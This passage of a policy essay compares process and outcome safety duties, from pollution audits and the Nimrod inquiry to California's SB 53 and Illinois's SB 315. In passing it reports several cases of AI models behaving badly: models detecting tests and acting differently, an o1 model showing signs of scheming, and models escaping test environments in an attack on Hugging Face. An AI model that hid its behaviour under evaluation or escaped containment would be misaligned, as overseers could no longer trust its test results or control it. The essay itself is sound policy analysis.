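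To separate the laws' effect from such trends, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in states that had adopted planning laws with those in states that had not. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a survey of regulatory methods, reports that the laws reduced toxic releases by 30%, but that the difference had disappeared once a law had been in force for six years.

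The effect may have faded because plants made the cheap improvements first and then treated planning as routine paperwork. Or they may have kept their gains while plants in other states caught up, in which case the laws brought the reductions forward by several years. The first explanation should worry a regulator much more, because it implies that the same duty produces less safety each time a company repeats it.

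A later comparison found a smaller effect. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced releases by 11% to 15%.

All these figures rely on plants' own reports. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. If a plant cuts its use from just above that threshold to just below it, it stops reporting and its releases seem to fall to zero, even if they have hardly changed. A research summary published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that this effect could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts. Comparing states does not fully solve the problem, because plants in states with a planning law have an extra reason to drop below the threshold.

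The effect of closer monitoring is also hard to infer from such data. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A rise might only mean that plants were reporting more honestly.

### Certified safety management and injuries

Companies can also adopt a planning standard voluntarily and pay an outside firm to certify that they follow it. The main standard for workplace safety was OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001. It requires a company to have procedures for finding and controlling hazards, but does not set a maximum injury rate. Heras-Saizarbitoria (2019) notes that very few studies had judged the standard by accident or injury rates, even though it is supposed to reduce them.

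Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, filled part of the gap by matching certification records with US government injury data. They found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%, a substantial effect for a standard that prescribes only procedures.

The study has limits that its promoters tend to leave out. BSI, a British certification company, puts the number of certified workplaces in the study at roughly 300 and describes the benefits of such standards as conclusively proved. Another certifier, Bureau Veritas, reports in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* that the certification data came from the certifiers' own association. The researchers did not rely on the certifiers for the injury figures, which makes the result more credible, but employers supply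 those figures. A company that seeks certification may also be more attentive to safety anyway.

The same difficulty affects research on environmental management systems, which are the equivalent procedures for pollution. Coglianese and Nash describe a wood products company that adopted such a system and improved, but only after the government had sued it over illegal emissions, so the lawsuit might explain both changes. Most of the larger studies they review find that companies with these systems pollute less. But British sites that adopted them had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions than similar sites, although they kept better records and trained their workers more.

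Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001 and business performance*, found that the benefits of the safety standard were weaker in organisations that rely on knowledge staff find hard to put into words, and where the consequences of accidents are hard to see. Both descriptions fit frontier model training better than factory work.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

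On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team from the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the UK government commissioned from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the safety case had missed the danger. Extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describe the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. BAE Systems presented the task as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". One of the open hazards was the risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where the review concluded that the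 fire had probably started.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so the people writing the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already held. In *Piper 25*, a later speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he also mentioned reorganisation and funding cuts at the ministry, and described the underlying causes as a failure of leadership, culture and priorities.

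Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", in which documents take the place of the safety they describe. The symptoms he lists in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) include excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operate the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. An auditor could have confirmed that every step had taken place without noticing that the aircraft was dangerous.

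Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the consultancy Risktec, lists his other proposals, which include keeping such documents short, proportionate and "home-grown", meaning that the operator writes them. Outsourcing had produced a large document that few people in the air force needed to understand.

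An inquiry into a single disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, because it does not cover the aircraft that never caught fire. There is little wider evidence. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas since the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and HSE has to approve each one. Norway requires similar plans, but its regulator does not have to approve them. Comparing the two systems might show how much approval matters, but according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, it was too early in 2015 to measure how well either controlled the risks of drilling.

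### How procedures become proof of compliance

The people responsible for the Nimrod mistook safety on paper for actual safety. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how courts can make the same mistake. She studied employment discrimination law, which forbids unequal treatment but gives employers little guidance on how to avoid it.

Employers responded to the uncertainty by writing anti-discrimination policies, setting up grievance procedures and appointing equal opportunity officers. Personnel managers and lawyers then promoted these structures as what a law-abiding employer should have. As they became common, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman used the term symbolic compliance for structures that signalled respect for the law but did little to fulfil its purpose. In her account, companies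 shaped the meaning of the law that regulated them.

Edelman and her colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power and the legal claim required the judge to assess something about the organisation that could not be directly observed.

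In 1998 the US Supreme Court held, in two cases on sexual harassment by supervisors, that an employer can sometimes escape liability by showing both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The defence does not apply if the harassment led to a penalty such as dismissal. A complaints procedure is an obvious way for an employer to show that it took care, but it is not conclusive on its own.

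The study measured what judges accepted, not how much discrimination took place. Some of the procedures may have worked, in which case judges were right to give them weight. Most disputes also end without a written opinion, and the ones that reach a judge may not be typical. The finding is still relevant to a duty of reasonable care for frontier developers, because their precautions are just as hard for a judge to observe. A court that cannot assess a model's safeguards may instead ask whether the developer had a safety framework, a responsible officer and a complete set of records. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, judges can require more than the industry's usual practice, but they need evidence of what other precautions were possible.

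### Who pays the auditor

If judges and regulators cannot tell whether a company's documents match what it does, they can ask an outside auditor to check. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this arrangement matters.

Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

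Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
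- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

To judge the reform, the researchers needed to know how bad ordinary audits were, so they also sent engineers to a sample of plants still under the old system. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. The table shows how many particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

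| Who took the reading | Plants under the old system | Plants under the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut the rate of false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one because it changed their incentives rather than their expertise.

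About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found that it was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. This average fall was modest relative to how widely readings vary, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate audits put those plants at the most risk of punishment, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

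The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. The researchers argue that the parts support each other. For example, higher pay alone would not stop an auditor from pleasing the client, and random checks would achieve less if plants could still choose their auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator took part from the start. The results may therefore be better than a reluctant agency would achieve.

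Gujarat's auditors were checking an outcome duty. Each plant had to keep its pollution below a set limit, and anyone with the right instrument could measure whether it did. An independent auditor of frontier AI could likewise repeat a test of a model's abilities, but has no instrument for measuring the probability of a catastrophe. Random checks would therefore catch a developer that misreported its test results, but would do much less against one that reported them accurately and drew an optimistic conclusion.

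### Outcome standards can fail as well

Process duties look weak in the Nimrod case, but outcome duties can fail too. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit in ordinary driving. Their software detected official tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

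Regulators had set a clear numerical limit on emissions, but they tested cars in the laboratory. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board. Once regulators had the road data, Volkswagen could not defend itself by pointing to its procedures, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Regulators had to question the company for a year before it admitted the breach, but showing the breach was much simpler than showing that the Nimrod's safety case was inadequate, which required a public inquiry.

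Like Volkswagen's cars, a frontier AI model could behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. This could happen without any fraud by the developer, since the model itself may detect that it is being tested. The remedy in Volkswagen's case was to measure the cars in ordinary use. The equivalent for a model is to monitor what it does after release or during use inside the company.

A performance standard for buildings failed in New Zealand because nobody could check the result in time. The country had replaced detailed building rules with a code that specified how a building should perform and let builders choose the materials. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, drawing on Peter May's 2003 research, describes how builders began to use cheaper new materials for apartment blocks. Neither the builders nor the regulators had enough experience with these materials to know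 whether they would keep out water. The materials let water in, and several thousand homes and apartment buildings were later found to be at risk of collapse.

The code set an outcome duty, but officials had to approve buildings before anyone could observe the outcome, so they relied on predictions about untried materials. A law that limited the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would put its regulator in the same position, except that leaks in a wall eventually become visible and the owner can sometimes repair them.

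Outcome standards can work well when the measure is good, but companies will still exploit gaps in it. In 1975 the United States set fuel economy standards for new cars, and fuel economy then improved roughly in line with them. When the standards stopped rising, manufacturers used further engine advances to increase power and acceleration instead. The standards were looser for light trucks than for cars, so manufacturers redesigned large cars to count as trucks, which greatly increased sales of sport utility vehicles. Manufacturers met the standards, but drivers burned more fuel than lawmakers had intended.

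### What success depended on, and how far frontier AI meets it

Both outcome duties and procedural duties have improved safety, so the type of duty does not determine whether it works. The clearest success, in Gujarat, combined a measurable limit, auditors independent of the plants, and a regulator willing to punish violations. The Nimrod's safety case had a regulator of sorts and an independent adviser, but nobody compared its claims with the actual condition of the aircraft. Road tests exposed Volkswagen because they compared the company's claims with its cars' actual emissions.

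Outsiders can check some claims about frontier AI in this way, by trying to get past a model's filters, looking for unreported test results or inspecting whether the promised security controls exist. They cannot check a claim that the chance of disaster is very low. The evidence from Gujarat therefore supports independent checks on the facts in a safety framework or risk report, but it does not show that such checks would make the overall risk estimate reliable.

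Success also depended on what the company stood to lose. Massachusetts could leave plants to decide whether to carry out their plans because many of the projects saved money. Some safeguards similarly serve both a frontier developer and the public, such as filters that stop a model from embarrassing the company or breaking the law. Delaying a profitable model, by contrast, saves the developer nothing unless the delay prevents a disaster that would have ruined the company. It therefore belongs in the bottom row of Coglianese and Lazer's table, where the regulator has to enforce both the assessment and the response.

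The small number of frontier developers makes this enforcement easier. The US rule on chemical safety covered more than 25,000 sites, too many for the regulator to study each plan. In 2002, officials in the two largest meat inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plant's plan. A regulator with a dozen experts could read every frontier developer's framework closely and keep questioning the developer about it. But unlike the meat inspectors, its staff would need to understand the hazard well enough to see what the plan had left out.

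The small number of developers is a handicap in other respects. Bennear could detect an effect because she had thousands of plants on each side of the comparison, and the Gujarat experiment randomised hundreds. Nobody could measure whether a planning duty makes six developers 20% safer. Auditor independence is also harder to arrange. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the researchers could assign them at random because many wanted the work. An AI auditor with only a few possible clients has more to lose from offending one of them, and most experts in frontier models have worked for a developer.

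In most of these industries, accidents were frequent enough for people to notice and correct a bad plan. Every year, employers learn how many workers were hurt and food inspectors learn how many samples were contaminated. A frontier developer may go years without the kind of accident its plan is meant to prevent, and a long record without disaster can make the people assessing the risk complacent, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft. Smaller failures could provide some of the missing experience, as the attack on Hugging Face did for OpenAI's test environments. But other developers and regulators can learn from these failures only if the company reports them, and that attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

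Bennear's effect may have faded because plants ran out of cheap improvements. Frontier developers are less likely to run out, because each new model brings new hazards to find, so frequent reassessment might keep producing real findings. But a regulator that takes a year to review a plan would be judging safeguards for a model the company had already replaced. New Zealand's builders adopted new materials before anyone knew how they would weather. Frontier developers are in a similar position with almost every release, and they have less time to learn how a model behaves before releasing the next one.

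## Whether process duties keep pressure on developers

A duty puts pressure on a developer if it makes the developer add safeguards it would otherwise have skipped, or hold back a model it would otherwise have released. Defenders of process duties think converting an outcome duty into a duty of effort keeps pressure on developers that a stricter rule would soon lose. Critics think the conversion removes the pressure and leaves the paperwork. The dispute rests largely on argument, because nobody can repeat the Gujarat experiment with half a dozen frontier developers.

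### The case for conversion

The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If developers cannot show that they have achieved an outcome, a rule that demands it will not last. Developers will ignore it, governments will waive it, or someone will produce a false demonstration.
2. If developers can meet a duty, regulators can enforce it.
3. Enforcement improves safety practice, produces records and exposes the least careful developers.
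4. A process duty therefore keeps more pressure on developers than a rule they cannot meet.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim that rules that cannot be met do not last. HSE chose not to enforce its limits on purely societal risks, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two weeks after announcing that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached a key threshold. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case claimed to demonstrate safety but did not.

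A developer can always meet a strict rule by not building the model, so the rule is impossible to meet only for a company that has already decided to go ahead. Under Kalkar, the lack of a necessary precaution was a reason to refuse the licence. A rule of that kind would stop a model that nobody can show is safe enough. It is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can usually tell whether a company has released a model, while judging safeguards takes expertise.

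Defenders can reply that no legislature has yet had the political support to stop a frontier model this way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York repealed its release ban within months of enacting it. These episodes show that strict rules are hard to keep in place, but they don't show that such rules fail where governments keep them.

The choice depends partly on how likely a strict rule is to survive. Suppose a careless developer's model causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a process duty would reduce that by 20%, about as much as certified safety management reduced workplace injuries. The process duty would save 2,000 expected lives a year. A strict rule that survived would save all 10,000, so it would be the better choice if it had more than a 1 in 5 chance of surviving. The 20% comes from workplaces where accidents are common enough to learn from, so the figure for frontier AI may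 be much lower. A process duty would save no lives in the test case, because the developer has no safeguard left to add.

### Whether regulators can enforce what developers can meet

The dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex tested the claim that regulators can enforce a duty that developers can meet. OpenAI's defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI based this conclusion on proxy tests and expert judgement, and that the company has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

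Whether the company had taken a promised step thus depended on what its model could do, which no available test could settle. The process duty was subject to the same uncertainty that makes outcome duties hard to enforce. A framework could avoid this by requiring the safeguards whenever a model passes a stated score on a named test, but the company writes the framework and benefits from looser wording.

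Outside auditors could help. On 6 July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as the first US state AI law to require independent audits. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year and show it unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor must report significant departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An auditor could have established which proxy tests OpenAI ran and how the model scored. But the audit checks whether the developer met the law's requirements for frameworks, so a developer with an undemanding framework may pass easily. The developer also chooses its own auditor, and that arrangement produced false readings in Gujarat.

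Judging quality also takes information that developers may withhold. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, a state with legal powers to demand documents struggled to find out what had happened even after a public accident. Assessing a risk that had not yet caused an accident would have been even harder.

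### Whether practice improves fast enough

Enforced planning can improve practice, as it did for a few years with toxic chemicals. But frontier models also become more dangerous as they become more capable. Nobody has measured the rates of these two effects, but invented ones show how they could combine. If better practice removed 20% of the risk each year while new capabilities raised it by 50%, the risk would still grow by 20% a year, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. After five years it would be 2.5 times its starting level, compared with 7.6 times without the duty. The duty would have prevented most of the increase, but the public would still be in more danger every year.

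Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, gives an example of a framework falling behind. When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. About a year later, its o1 model was more capable and had shown signs of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, which the framework did not cover.

Records may also expose fewer careless developers than defenders hope. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must report on warnings from employees. According to the law firm ZwillGen, both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not learn which company had the incidents. Developers' frameworks and transparency reports do carry their names. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations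 on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, which should make these documents easier to compare. Readers will then be able to see which developers have thin plans, but they will learn of poor safeguards only if the plans reveal them.

SB 53 did not require the most useful disclosures of 2026. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

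Defenders can cite this as how a process duty should develop, since an accident revealed a gap and the regulated company asked the state to close it. But under OpenAI's narrow proposal, an escape that exposed no confidential data would still go unreported. OpenAI also did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendment failed.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 more modestly, as a source of evidence for better rules. They want California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. This defence is the hardest to refute, but it depends on the better rules arriving before the risks they are meant to limit.

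### The case against conversion

Critics can set out their argument in the same way:

1. A safety rule puts pressure on a developer only if someone can use it to forbid a release.
2. A developer can meet the converted duty and still go ahead at any level of residual risk.
3. Documents cost less than safety, so developers put their effort into documents.
4. A record of diligence can protect the developer in court and reassure the public.
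5. Conversion therefore removes the pressure and may leave the public worse off than no rule at all.

The opening claim is too strong. Massachusetts's planning law never forbade plants to use toxic chemicals, yet plants reduced their releases, partly because many of the changes saved money. A developer may likewise add a filter to avoid a scandal. Still, a rule can rarely make a company give up a profitable model for long unless someone can use the rule to forbid its release. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in autumn 2026 without being legally required to, but their sacrifices have so far been limited.

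The type of duty determines whether a developer can release a model at any level of residual risk. ALARP and negligence can both forbid a release if a court counts withholding the model as a precaution, although no court has yet applied either to a frontier model. SB 53 cannot forbid a release, because none of its duties depends on how large the risk is.

### What the frameworks leave out

Some critics think company frameworks also let developers proceed without considering how much risk remains. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but the three writers' views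 are their own.

They object that each framework has the developer list the dangers it can foresee, test for them and add safeguards when a test finds one. No framework includes an estimate of the total risk, or of the chance that the list is incomplete, that a test misses a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails. A developer that goes ahead anyway acts as if all these chances were small.

Suppose a developer is 95% sure that it has listed every dangerous ability, 95% sure that its tests would detect them and 95% sure that its safeguards would hold. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of at least one failure. Even if only one such failure in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the risk would be about 1 in 7,000.

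Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its framework's commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. It also promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues object that a low estimate of the risk would justify the omission, but a lack of understanding does not. They also note that Anthropic deleted an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

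They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they are willing to accept, and to explain how they reached each figure. Developers should then either stop or explain why continuing is worth the risk. The main reason to publish the figures is to let other people dispute them.

The strongest reply is that a framework only sets minimum conditions, and a company that omits a danger from it is not claiming that the danger is small. The company shows its confidence when it decides to release a model, so it should have to justify itself then. Pistillo's proposals, which predate the MIRI essay, would require this by having developers write safety cases at set stages of development and choose safeguards according to how confident each case was. A standards body would also define "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities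 a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous, so that every developer watched for the same warning signs.

This reply shows that a framework could form part of a sound system, but it does not justify the frameworks of early 2025. Stelling and colleagues later gave every company a poor score for defining how much risk it would accept, which supports MIRI's description. Anthropic's Risk Reports have since done more to justify its decisions, but the rewrite that introduced them also removed the promise to stop.

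Publishing a number would not by itself restrain the test-case developer, which could announce its estimate of 1 in 100, explain why it thinks the model is worthwhile, and go ahead. Collman and colleagues would want the figures to reach at least regulators or auditors who could halt the research. Without such a body, their demand would amount to a more informative process duty.

### When documents help the other side

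Documents cost much less than safeguards. Under Hand's formula, the test-case developer might have to spend up to £10 billion a year on a safeguard that halved its risk, whereas a small team could write its framework and reports for a few million. If a regulator looks only at documents, the developer does not improve its standing with the regulator by spending more on safeguards.

Documents can also be used in court against a company that wrote or ignored them. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state's Attorney General said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for negligence, two for product liability and four for deceptive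 trade practices. California's lawsuit relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, which the state calls misleading. A developer that writes reassuring documents without doing the work they describe therefore takes a legal risk.

These records matter because laws on negligence, deception and nuisance make the underlying conduct unlawful. A memo describing a danger can prove a breach only if the company had a duty to address the danger or be honest about it. If legislators removed those duties, the same memo would do the company little harm.

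### Whether a safety plan should protect a developer from lawsuits

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have moved in that direction. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protection would also cover attacks with biological or nuclear weapons that the model helped to create.

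OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports the law professor Anat Lior's point that a company's state of mind is not usually a legal consideration when its activity is highly dangerous. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, objects that developers would receive near-total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement. The bill contained no means of enforcing the safety plan.

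The shield would also reward developers for not estimating risk. American law usually treats someone as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The developer in the test case wrote down a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a million deaths, so claimants could argue that releasing the model was reckless. A competitor with an identical model and an equally polished plan, but no estimate, would be much safer in court.

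Some protection is arguably justified, because the fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from assessing their risks honestly. A narrower rule could address that fear by keeping the risk assessment itself out of evidence while letting injured people sue. Many US states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors in this way. Claimants would lose some of their best evidence, but they could still argue that the developer had left out a reasonable precaution.

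Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, a frontier AI law that OpenAI also endorsed. Wilson Sonsini mentions no such shield in its account of the law. SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act forbid private lawsuits for breaches of the acts themselves, but this does not in itself prevent an ordinary negligence claim.

In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

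### Whether candour brings outside action

A candid safety plan or report can alarm people, although critics also fear that publishing a plan reassures those who ought to be alarmed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks, and OpenAI itself asked for a stricter law 18 days later. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wanted a national law that included a way to pause development. The Attorney General opened an investigation and then sued.

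All of this followed an accident with an identifiable victim. Nobody has yet tested how the public would respond to a developer that calmly reported a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe, and a company expecting uproar might soften its wording. Developers may also learn from the lawsuit that frankness carries legal risk. OpenAI's spokesperson complained, in a statement quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. But the state accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so developers may also conclude that partial disclosure is risky.

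Disclosing risks helps only if someone can act on the disclosure, and the companies that report the risks also lobby over who will have that power. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the draft. Anthropic publishes more about its risks than its competitors do, so its draft shows that a company can be open about a danger and still prefer weak powers to stop it.

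### Where the loss occurs

People often discuss conversion as a single change, but it has two steps, and each lets a different kind of developer go ahead.

| Step | What the developer no longer has to do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| From outcome to best effort | Keep the risk below a limit | A careful developer whose model is still dangerous |
| From best effort to process | Take every reasonable precaution | A careless developer with complete records |

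The test case isolates the effect of replacing an outcome duty with a best-effort duty. The developer has taken every precaution, so replacing the best-effort duty with a process duty gives it no further benefit unless best effort would have required it to hold the model back. Real developers are less careful, and most could promise far more just by copying one another's frameworks. For them, the change from a best-effort duty to a process duty matters too.

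The size of each loss depends on how much of the risk reasonable safeguards can remove. Let *R* be the expected deaths a year from a model whose developer takes only the precautions that are in its own interest, and let *s* be the share of those deaths that reasonable safeguards would prevent. Suppose, for simplicity, that a best-effort duty requires the safeguards but never requires the developer to hold the model back, and that an outcome duty prevents almost all the deaths. Then moving from an outcome duty to a best-effort duty adds (1 − *s*) × *R* deaths a year, and moving from a best-effort duty to a process duty adds *s* × *R*. If *R* is 20,000, the losses are as follows.

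| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | Lives lost by moving from outcome to best effort | Lives lost by moving from best effort to process |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000 a year | 18,000 a year |
| 50% | 10,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
| 10% | 18,000 a year | 2,000 a year |

The middle row leaves 10,000 expected deaths after the safeguards, as in the test case. Misuse of current models may be nearer the top row, since filters, vetted access and good security make it harder for attackers to get useful help. Loss of control over much more capable models may be nearer the bottom row, because nobody yet knows how to assure their safety. A government therefore has most to lose by giving up the duty of care if it worries mainly about misuse, and by giving up the limit if it worries mainly about loss of control.

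If nobody can show that the risk is below a limit, legislators have a reason to require effort instead. This usual reason for conversion does not justify dropping the duty of care as well, because a court can often tell whether a developer left out a safeguard that its competitors used. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain neither a limit nor a duty of care.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues raise a separate reason for this further step, the worry that rules may be premature. This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests or filters, but a weaker one against reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes as knowledge improves. A better argument is that few judges or officials could yet assess a frontier developer's precautions. A duty of care might then turn into a process duty without any change to its wording, much as Edelman found in discrimination law.

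Ordinary negligence law still applies alongside SB 53, so California has not abandoned reasonable care. It has left the standard mainly to lawsuits after someone is hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state enforce it earlier. The lawsuit over Hugging Face may give the state some of that power. Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", which is a best-effort duty that covers testing as well as release. If the court agrees, and reasons as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the carelessness of other tug owners was no excuse, OpenAI will gain little from saying that every major lab has the same problem.

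## Best-effort duties that keep a limit

Legislators can combine a duty of effort with a power to stop the activity. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including the new acts in California and New York. Other designs differ in who can refuse a model and what evidence is required.

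### A limit set by a regulator

The simplest design is a limit on risk that the developer does not choose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave an early account of how this could work, separating limits by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. That number is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, so it should only be used to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold states how likely a given harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

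Many industries compare their risk estimates directly with a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates for AI are still too unreliable to decide anything alone, so they mainly recommend using the threshold indirectly. After setting it, one models the steps that lead from an AI capability to the harm and works out which capability would push the risk over the threshold. Everyday decisions then depend on whether a model has that capability, which is easier to test.

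Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. It believes that ten groups attempt one each year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without help. The model may then raise each group's chance by 1 in 10,000, a relative increase of 10%. With fifty groups, the permitted increase falls to 2%, and with two it rises to 50%. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of groups, which the regulator can only guess.

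Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They warn that thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Setting a threshold means deciding how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these decisions, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds immediately.

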